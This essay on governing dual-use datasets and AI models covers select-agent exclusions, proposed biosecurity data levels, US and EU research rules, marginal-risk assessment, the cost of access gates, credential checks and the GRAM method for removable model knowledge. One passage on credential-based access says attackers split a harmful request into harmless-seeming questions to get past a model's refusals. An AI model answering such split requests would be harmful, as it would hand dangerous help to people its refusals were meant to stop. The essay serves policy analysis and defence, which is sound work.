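American rules for dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents, also cover real material that no longer does its usual harm. A laboratory can ask the government to exclude a weakened strain, or a toxin modified to be less toxic, from the rules. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* requires that the strain or toxin not be a severe danger to people, animals or animal products.

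A weakened strain is judged by what it can do, even though it comes from the dangerous strain and may be almost identical to it genetically. However, the government does not rely on a laboratory's own judgement that a strain is weak. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, agents that are no longer viable and toxins that are no longer toxic fall outside the rules altogether, but weakened strains do so only once the programme has determined that they pose no significant threat.

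The programme bases its decision on published studies, information from the laboratory and expert advice. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Exclusion Guidance Document*, the programme may consult a committee of government specialists from several departments. A laboratory that disagrees with the decision can ask for reconsideration, and the government must then give its reasons in writing.

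Unlike the disarmed malware, an excluded strain loses its exemption if someone does anything to it that restores or increases its virulence. In one such case, according to a Federal Register notice, the expert committee reviewed a 2024 study of modified versions of an excluded vaccine strain and concluded that they were more virulent than the parent strain.

The exclusion therefore covers only the strain that the experts reviewed, not anything made from it. The same principle would be useful for data. If one team deletes a dangerous column before publishing a dataset, and another team works out the column and puts it back, the original judgement that the data were safe does not apply to the new version.

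The rest of the arrangement is harder to apply to datasets. An inspector can visit a laboratory that keeps a strain, but thousands of strangers may have copies of a dataset, and none of them has to tell anyone what they have added to it. If a dataset loses its exemption after people have downloaded it, that can only affect what the authors and hosts do next.

### Biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying graded controls directly to data. It sorts biological data into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) according to what an AI system could learn from them. This is a test of transfer, applied to a model instead of a student.

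| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing covered below, which is the case for the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the ability to spread to new species | Accredited users |
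| BDL-3 | Worrying traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | How such traits could become worse than in known natural strains, for viruses likely to cause human pandemics | Screening of users beforehand |

At the top two levels, scientists would also work inside a trusted research environment. They would run their code on the secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. This is the data equivalent of keeping a model on the authors' own servers.

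Each level above zero covers data "reasonably anticipated to enable" an AI system to learn the traits in question, whether or not the data are artificial. BDL-1, for example, includes viral protein structures predicted by a model as well as those measured in a laboratory.

Under the proposal, the scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government grantees.

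Bloomfield and colleagues say more about lifting controls than about imposing them later. They want the government to remove restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly can then save lives. They also want the board to revisit the framework regularly, so a type of data could presumably move up a level. But the framework covers only newly created data and has no procedure for withdrawing data already public. An exemption could therefore end for future data of the same kind while the old data stayed open.

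### How good is the case for the levels?

There is some evidence that models are less capable in areas left out of their training data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, excluded certain viral data from training, and both models did worse on tasks about viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on this kind of data, it improved at those tasks. O'Brien and colleagues found similar results when they filtered the training text of language models, although further training seems to have made up for the missing data more easily in Evo 2.

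The levels also rest on the assumption, which Bloomfield and colleagues discuss, that data give a model abilities closely related to what the data describe. They rank measurements of what a virus does above its genetic sequence because they think the sequence alone is a poor guide. But several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If models can learn the more worrying traits from less restricted data, the levels are in the wrong order or the lowest ones are too lenient, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then need to revise the levels.

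The levels are also vaguely defined. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American policy for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague to apply consistently, but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They see the definitions as a first draft and want the board to replace them with objective rules. Until it does, two scientists could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

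*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but suggests that it might have restricted much of the early laboratory research on the new coronavirus. The exception for outbreaks partly addresses this concern, but it would work only if someone recognised the outbreak and lifted the controls within days. Even then, scientists would have lacked open access to restricted data on related viruses before the outbreak began.

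The five levels have considerable support in principle. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) cites more than 100 researchers who called for action to prevent the misuse of AI systems trained on biological data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that these researchers endorsed a framework under which most biological data would stay open. According to Bloomfield and Berke's paper, they endorsed data controls in general, which is weaker than endorsing these five levels.

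There seems to be no general numerical threshold for how far artificial data must be from real data. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to specify which virus families, types of data and quantities belong at each level, but they propose no quantities themselves. The select-agent criterion is a judgement about severity, and SOREL-20M relies on whether a file runs. A single threshold would probably mislead, because how closely data resembles the real thing can be a poor guide to how it functions.

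### Four datasets compared

Two recent benchmarks are useful for trying out the tests on less alarming data. Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalCompass*, test methods for working out which of several changing quantities influence the others. They generate their data from equations, so that they know the right answer. In the simpler version, each quantity depends on its own past and that of the others:

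$$x_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} A_l\, x_{t-l} + u_t,$$

where $x_t$ lists the values at time $t$, the tables $A_l$ say how strongly each value depends on those $l$ steps earlier, $L$ is the longest delay, and $u_t$ is random noise. Yi and colleagues then spoil the series on purpose, with missing values, measurement errors, trends and seasonal swings, because real data have these faults.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) ask models to check whether a completed Sudoku is valid. A standard board has to satisfy 27 rules, one for each row, column and block. A program solves for a valid board, makes more by swapping digits or rearranging rows and columns, and corrupts valid boards to make invalid ones. The model sees a picture of the board with the printed clues in black, the solution handwritten in blue, and sometimes small pencil-style notes in the corners. The researchers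 chose the task because a person checks a board in a fixed number of steps, which makes it easy to count the work a model saves. They mention a real example of automating this kind of check, which is making sure that official documents have a response in every mandatory section.

The next table compares these two with a hypothetical collection of synthetic phishing emails and with AI-redesigned proteins like those Wittmann and colleagues studied. "Far" means that the data pass the test. E marks entries based on evidence, either about how the data were produced or from testing them, and J marks judgements.

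| Data | Origin | Resemblance | Function | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series from a formula | Far: they come from equations (E) | Fairly near: they imitate the faults of real data (E) | Far: the numbers do nothing by themselves (J) | Far from any harmful task (J) |
| Sudoku validation | Far for the boards, which come from a solver (E); perhaps near for the handwriting (J) | Near: the pictures imitate puzzles that a person has filled in (E) | Far: a finished puzzle can't hurt anyone (J) | Perhaps near to checking forms, but far from any harmful task (J) |
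| Synthetic phishing emails | Depends on what the generator learned from (J) | Near: they read like real phishing (J) | Near: a fraudster could send them after changing a few names (J) | Near: they could train a person or a model to write more (J) |
| AI-redesigned proteins | Near: each starts from a real protein of concern (E) | Can be far as chains, but near in predicted shape (E) | Uncertain: harmless stand-ins did not reliably keep their activity (E), but the dangerous versions might differ (J) | Uncertain: they might help to train a better design model (J) |

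The letters in the table don't show how confident a reader should be in each entry. Every entry for the phishing emails is a judgement, but few people would dispute them, because anyone can read an email and tell whether it would fool somebody. Two careful studies have examined the proteins, yet the proteins' function is still the least certain entry in the table. Expertise and testing matter most when a reader can't tell what an item does by looking at it.

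The time series and the puzzles also resemble real ones to some extent, but this hardly matters because resemblance is a problem only if the real thing is harmful. A realistic Sudoku, for example, is harmless. If the handwriting came from real people, the team should check that they agreed to its use, but that is a question of privacy and consent rather than misuse.

All the entries on transfer are judgements, because answering the question properly takes an experiment. Someone would have to measure a model on the real task, train it on the artificial data, and measure it again:

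$$\text{transfer} = \text{score after training} - \text{score before training}.$$

If a model correctly checks 60% of real tax forms before training on Sudoku boards and 63% afterwards, the transfer is three percentage points. Ideally, the researchers would also train a copy of the model on unrelated data for the same length of time, to see whether any extra training would have helped.

Running this experiment on a real harmful task could itself be dangerous or illegal, so researchers can use a harmless stand-in, as Ikonomova and colleagues did with proteins and as the WMDP benchmark does with questions that come close to dangerous knowledge. They then need some reason to believe that the stand-in behaves like the real task, which is the same test of transfer applied to the experiment. The experiment isn't worth the trouble for a set of Sudoku boards. But for an artificial office network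 that trains models to break in, a before-and-after test on a different artificial network would take little effort and would show whether the model had learned a general skill or only the layout of the first network.

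## Who should decide to relax safeguards, and how?

Authors usually know a release better than anyone else, but they are poorly placed to decide on its safeguards alone. Safeguards take up their time and reduce their readership, while most of the harm prevented would happen to strangers. Several other people or bodies could make or check the decision. They all know less about the release, but some have much more power to enforce safeguards.

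| Decider | What they can see | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Everything in the release, but not what strangers will do with it | Any safeguard, until other people have copies |
| Conference ethics reviewers | The submission, if someone flags it | Nothing directly, though programme chairs can reject the paper |
| Institution | Plans and work in progress, if staff report them | Approval, training and discipline |
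| Funder | The proposal and later reports | Conditions on the money, and exclusion from future grants |
| Company that hosts a model | Users' queries, and whatever users prove about themselves | Refusals and closed accounts |
| State | Whatever people must report by law, and intelligence | Licences, fines and prosecution |

### Reviewers and institutions

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS only advise, and the conference does not publicly label the papers they examine (NeurIPS, 2026). The ethics review of an accepted paper becomes public only if its authors choose. This protects authors from unfounded suspicion but makes it harder for other researchers to learn which risks the reviewers thought acceptable. NeurIPS can investigate a paper after publication, revoke its published status and inform the authors' institutions, but by then other people may have copies of the data.

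FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, gives its programme chairs a more direct role. They study each flagged paper, can ask extra reviewers with relevant expertise to assess it, and use those assessments in the final decision (FAccT, 2026).

Reviewers for the language-processing conferences look for a "substantial ethical issue", which ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines as an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms. This definition keeps the job manageable, but it lets through any risk that most of the field already takes. If dozens of teams have published chatbot-written phishing emails, one more collection is within the norms. Reviewers also have to justify each flag, and the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* says that too many flags burden the process and may hold up valuable research. This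 process can catch unusual papers, but reviewers won't check every "N/A" answer.

A university can act earlier, before a project starts. But in machine learning, university ethics boards typically review projects with human participants or annotators and rarely consider the effects on society, according to *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes an alternative proposed by Bernstein and colleagues in 2021, an Ethics and Society Review board that examines research proposals for wider harms, including misuse. In a trial, the board's focus on ethics influenced the proposals. Plans are easy to change at that stage, but nobody yet knows exactly what the release will contain, so a board would probably need to review the project again before publication.

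Technical experts may also need help to judge misuse. CDT and Data & Society, two American nonprofits, argued in 2024 comments on draft government guidance that misuse depends on malicious people's aims and resources and on how well society can resist them. They wanted developers to consult social scientists, public health experts and the groups most likely to be targets. A bank's fraud team, for example, may well understand the danger of a set of synthetic phishing emails better than the people who trained the model that generated them.

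### American rules for biological research

The United States divides the decision about risky biological research among researchers, institutions, funders and the government. The current rules follow from President Trump's May 2025 executive order. It called for an end to dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a germ or toxin more harmful, and gave the White House 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy on dual-use research. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered in the meantime. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, suspended funding for the affected projects in June 2025, according to GAO, a government audit office.

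The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. Examples are helping a germ to spread, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might have such an outcome, it can get federal money after further review:

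1. The lead researcher decides whether the project could meet the definition and attests to this in writing.
2. If it could, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks.
3. A designated official at the institution certifies the application, under penalty of law.
4. The funder checks the researcher's statement and looks for dangers that he or she missed.
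5. A single national review body makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
6. The institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

The national body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers say their work is not dangerous, and nobody would know in advance which ones. This is like checking a random sample of N/A answers, which NeurIPS doesn't do. A researcher who deliberately gives a false answer can lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

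The policy is much more lenient towards computational work. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even designing new forms of germs, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. A team with no such involvement could therefore publish thousands of dangerous designs without breaking the ban. The policy does apply once researchers propose to use such work to make or modify a dangerous germ. The White House will also convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

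There are good reasons to regulate laboratory work and exempt computational work. Many computed designs don't work, and it is easier to check whether someone has made a germ than whether a file could help to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently asked Congress for mandatory screening of online orders for synthetic DNA, which would add another check at the laboratory stage. But oversight tied to federal grants won't stop a terrorist who downloads a design and makes it without one. Researchers shouldn't cite the exemption as a finding that computational releases are safe, because it only limits what the government regulates.

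The policy also does not cover most privately funded work. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although refusing may affect their chances of getting it later. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reported that, apart from the select-agent rules, no overarching federal law on laboratory safety had enforceable penalties. The U.S. Government accepts that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

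Critics of federal oversight disagree about whether it is too weak or too strict. The magazine Reason (2025) complains that a federal panel under an earlier policy reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Like the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, a panel can judge only the work that people send it. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some specialists worry the new limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

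The new policy is still untested. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets a deadline of 18 October 2026 for the review body and 17 November for funders' guidance, though another passage allows until January 2027 for guidance. Under the policy, the paused projects stay paused until both exist.

### The European Union's research exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a university team that builds a model organism and studies it in its own laboratory.

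These exemptions depend on purpose, whereas the American policy depends mainly on what the research could produce. It is harder to claim that a model is solely for research once anyone can download it, and a company that builds a product from it must follow the rules for that product. The Act covers AI systems and models, so a team that publishes only a dataset would usually have no duty under it to restrict access. As with work under the American exemption for computation, a dataset outside the law could still be unsafe to release.

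### Kaffee and colleagues' checklist

The law leaves most decisions about datasets and benchmarks to authors and their institutions, who need a way to make them. Kaffee and colleagues wrote a checklist for language-processing researchers after surveying them in 2022. Of the respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, respondents most often said they did nothing (31.8%). Most respondents worked in Europe or North America. People who cared about misuse were also more likely to finish the survey, so these figures may overstate how careful the field is.

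Respondents rated how vulnerable tasks in their own areas were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.0 for interpretability and 3.1 for resources and evaluation, compared with 4.3 for applications. These are only opinions, but researchers in the first two areas evidently didn't think that aiming to explain or measure models ruled out misuse.

The checklist has eight questions. The first is whether the authors have stated the intended use of what they release. The next four are whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The last three are about help from the institution: whether the authors used available resources to limit misuse and had relevant ethics training, and whether an ethics board reviewed and approved the release for dual use.

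This is more specific than asking whether a paper discusses risks, and it would make it harder to respond to a question about misuse by discussing privacy. But a "yes" to any of the middle four questions means only that harm is possible. A good method for forecasting time series could help an army plan its supplies, so the researchers who developed it would have to answer "yes" to the military question, as would the designers of a targeting system. Kaffee and colleagues also left out a question on crime because it was too broad and overlapped with the others, so researchers who write phishing emails would have to recognise fraud as a form of manipulation.

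Kaffee and colleagues call checklists a starting point and cite Widder and Nafus's criticism that checklists can shift responsibility away from the people who make software. Kaffee and colleagues hoped conferences would add their eight questions to existing forms. ACL Rolling Review's form for EMNLP 2025 still had one broad question about risks, and Jinnath and Zhao's study of the answers suggests that many authors would hurry through eight more. The questions would probably be more useful in a meeting at the start of a project, where a colleague can object to an answer.

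### Marginal risk, step by step

The marginal-risk framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) takes more work but is better at separating serious risks from trivial ones. For the invented benchmark of made-up office networks, its six steps might go as follows:

1. **Threat.** A small criminal gang trains an open model on the benchmark, then uses it to break into small firms and demand ransoms. "Hackers could misuse it" is too vague, because the later steps depend on the gang's skill and money.
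2. **Existing risk.** The team finds out how often such gangs already succeed with the tools and practice networks that anyone can get.
3. **Existing defences.** If the made-up networks contain only flaws that software updates fixed years ago, most firms may already be protected.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** The team trains one copy of a model on the benchmark and another on public practice networks, then tests both on networks that neither has seen. The difference between them is the evidence.
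5. **Ease of defence.** The team asks whether firms could use the benchmark to find and fix the same flaws, and how quickly small firms would do so.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The team records, for example, that it tested only a small model and assumed that the gang couldn't afford a larger one.

The framework doesn't always support release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases, they judged that open models at the time added little risk of people automating the search for software flaws, but considerable risk of people making fake intimate images.

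Others have since pointed out gaps in the framework. Its comparison goes out of date, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warned, and it doesn't define how much added risk is too much. CDT and Data & Society noticed the same gap in the draft government guidance and wanted developers to show how they decide what level of risk is reasonable.

A third problem is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten shops start selling lock picks, one after another, in a town with 40 burglaries a year, and each shop adds one burglary a year. No shop raises the total by more than 2.5%, but together they raise it by 25%, to 50. One answer is Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what the whole field should do. Another is to have someone other than the people releasing the work track the total added risk.

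### How hard is it to measure added risk?

The fourth step is the hardest, even with a large budget. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI models help people with little experience do laboratory biology. They gave 153 participants tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet.

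Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (5.2% against 6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal. On one task, growing cells, the AI group did better (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference could have been chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

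The interval includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling, so the trial does not prove that AI gives novices no help or that it makes them 40% more successful. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect on the main outcome only if AI raises the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 9% would take roughly 635 people in each group.

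The trial is still much better evidence than a test score, because people had to do the work with their hands. But it provides little evidence about newer models or about people with some training. A dataset author who writes "low marginal risk" without any experiment should describe that as a judgement, since even a trial with 153 people leaves this much doubt.

### When is a gate worth its cost?

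A simple rule can show how much a decision depends on such judgements. Let $p$ be the probability that an open release causes a harm that would not otherwise happen, and $H$ the cost of that harm. Let $f$ be the share of misuse that a gate would stop, and $C$ the cost of the gate, including the research that people don't do because they can't get the data. The gate is worth its cost when

$$f \times p \times H > C.$$

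Suppose the gate costs 200,000 dollars and stops half of the misuse, and the harm would cost 10 million dollars. The break-even probability is

$$p = \frac{C}{f \times H} = \frac{200{,}000}{0.5 \times 10{,}000{,}000} = 0.04.$$

The gate prevents an expected $100,000 of damage if the release has a 2% chance of causing the harm, and $300,000 if the chance is 6%. Only the second amount is more than the gate costs.

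When $p$ is uncertain, the rule uses its average, which can be far from its most likely value. For example, an author might think there is an 80% chance that $p$ is 0.01 and a 20% chance that it is 0.25. The average is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.058$, so the gate is worth having even though the most likely value is well below break-even.

The laboratory trial illustrates how wide the uncertainty can be. Suppose the harm has a 5% chance of happening without a release, and a release multiplies that chance by the same factor as AI multiplied success in the trial.

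| Factor | Chance of harm after release | Added probability $p$ | Is the gate worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 3.7% | −0.013 | No |
| 1.4 | 7.0% | 0.020 | No |
| 2.62 | 13.1% | 0.081 | Yes |

Two people who accept the same trial could therefore reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

If the harm $H$ would cost 10 billion dollars, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 25,000. A trial would need more than 450 million people in each group to detect a change that small, so the decision has to rest on other grounds, such as whether the released items would work and whether skill gained on them carries over to real tasks. Someone could also justify a gate on almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. A gate that slows vaccine research may also lead to deaths, so a very large $H$ sometimes comes with a very large $C$.

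The rule also treats both choices as final, although only open release is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a dataset is harmless and a 10% chance that $p$ is 0.2. The average $p$ is 0.02, so the rule favours release. But its creators could gate the data for a year at a cost of 50,000 dollars, find out which case is true, and pay the other 150,000 only if the data turn out to be dangerous.

| Choice | Expected cost of the gate | Expected harm | Total |
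|---|---|---|---|
| Release openly now | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Gate permanently | 200,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Gate for a year, test, then decide | 65,000 | 100,000 | 165,000 |

The temporary gate is the cheapest option here, and a permanent one is the most expensive. The temporary gate works only if the test costs less than 35,000 dollars and the authors run it, because a gate that nobody reviews stays in place permanently.

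The rule also helps explain why authors shouldn't decide alone. If they bear a tenth of the gate's cost and a thousandth of the harm, their break-even value of $p$ is 4. Since a probability can't be more than 1, a selfish author would never build the gate. Regulators have the opposite bias, because the public blames them for disasters but rarely notices the research their rules prevented.

Another reason to let institutions or repositories run gates is that they can share one gate across several datasets. Suppose ten datasets each have a $p$ of 0.01. Each separate gate would cost 200,000 dollars and prevent only 50,000 dollars of harm. One shared gate for all ten would prevent 500,000 dollars of harm and might cost only 300,000.

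### Relaxing safeguards for people instead of files

One option is to relax a safeguard only for people who have a good reason to use the dangerous part of a release, rather than for everyone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes this for AI models. The same virology question might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, so a model that relies only on the wording of a request will refuse some honest people and help some dangerous ones. An attacker can also split a harmful request into several technical questions that each seem harmless.

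Under Wybitul's proposal, a classifier would check whether the model's answer falls into a high-risk category, such as advanced bioengineering. If it does, the system would check the user's credentials before continuing. Users would confirm an institutional email address, and an authorised representative would vouch for their affiliation. Everyday questions would need no credentials, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. For borderline answers, the system would continue but save a record for later review.

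If this works, it lowers the cost of a gate, because most users never have to go through it. In the example above, a gate that costs 50,000 dollars instead of 200,000 breaks even at a $p$ of 0.01. But Wybitul reports no experiments testing the proposal, and he acknowledges that it could reduce privacy, give people unequal access and block harmless requests.

More fundamentally, checking people's affiliations does not reveal their intentions. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who would have passed any such check. Verification is more useful against outsiders, but it also makes insiders easier to trace.

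AI companies have started similar programmes. In February 2026, OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, which places fewer restrictions on defensive work by security professionals who verify their identity. But OpenAI decides who gets in, and outsiders have little way to tell whether it had good reasons for turning down a rival or a critic.

### GRAM: removable knowledge

Credentials control who gets an answer, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the model, where a clever prompt may still reach it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to make the knowledge itself removable. AE Studio, a software company, developed the method with Anthropic and named it GRAM, for Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules. It works as follows:

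1. The developers add extra neurons to every layer of a model and divide them into modules, one for each category of dual-use knowledge.
2. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way.
3. When it trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but only the virology module learns. The general weights stay frozen.
4. After training, the developers can delete the virology module for most users and keep it for approved ones.

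With four categories, each on or off, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model. Filtering the training data could achieve the same result, but the developers would have to train a separate model for each version.

The researchers tested GRAM in three ways. In a small model trained on synthetic children's stories, deleting a topic's module worked almost as well as training a new model without that topic. They then trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the knowledge about as effectively as filtering it out of the training data, with no loss of general performance. The knowledge was also about as hard to restore with a small amount of further training as it was after filtering, while knowledge suppressed by an unlearning method came back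 easily. Finally, GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes they compared, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

These results are especially promising for open release, because a developer could publish the weights without the dangerous modules and offer the full model to approved users on its own servers. But Anthropic calls the work preliminary and hasn't used GRAM in any production model. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and the researchers measured how well models predicted text, not how much they helped anyone do a task. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

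Deleting a module probably wouldn't stop a model from using a dangerous document that a user pastes into the prompt, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about text they were given. GRAM also depends on someone deciding which training text counts as virology, so someone still has to judge what is dangerous, but at an earlier stage.

### What gates cost outsiders

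Access based on credentials, such as the restrictions on a virology test, excludes people whom no recognised institution will vouch for. Wybitul wants companies to publish their requirements so that people can get the right credentials in advance. This would help a student at a little-known university more than it would help an independent auditor.

Fewer users also means fewer people who might find mistakes. Suppose each independent team that works with a dataset has a 10% chance of noticing a serious error. With 20 teams, the chance that at least one notices is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. With three teams it is 27%. If the dataset is a safety benchmark that companies rely on, a missed error could do more harm than the misuse the gate was meant to prevent. This loss belongs in $C$, although it is easy to leave out because no one is billed for it.

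Granting access by type of user also makes results harder to replicate, because two teams may be using different models. If an approved team publishes a result from a version that includes the virology module, a team without approval could run the same experiment on the public version and get a different answer. The first team should at least state which version it used, and the company should keep that version available long enough for others to check the result. A gatekeeper could also reserve some places for people who want to replicate published work, give reasons when it refuses them, and let them appeal to someone who doesn't work for the company.
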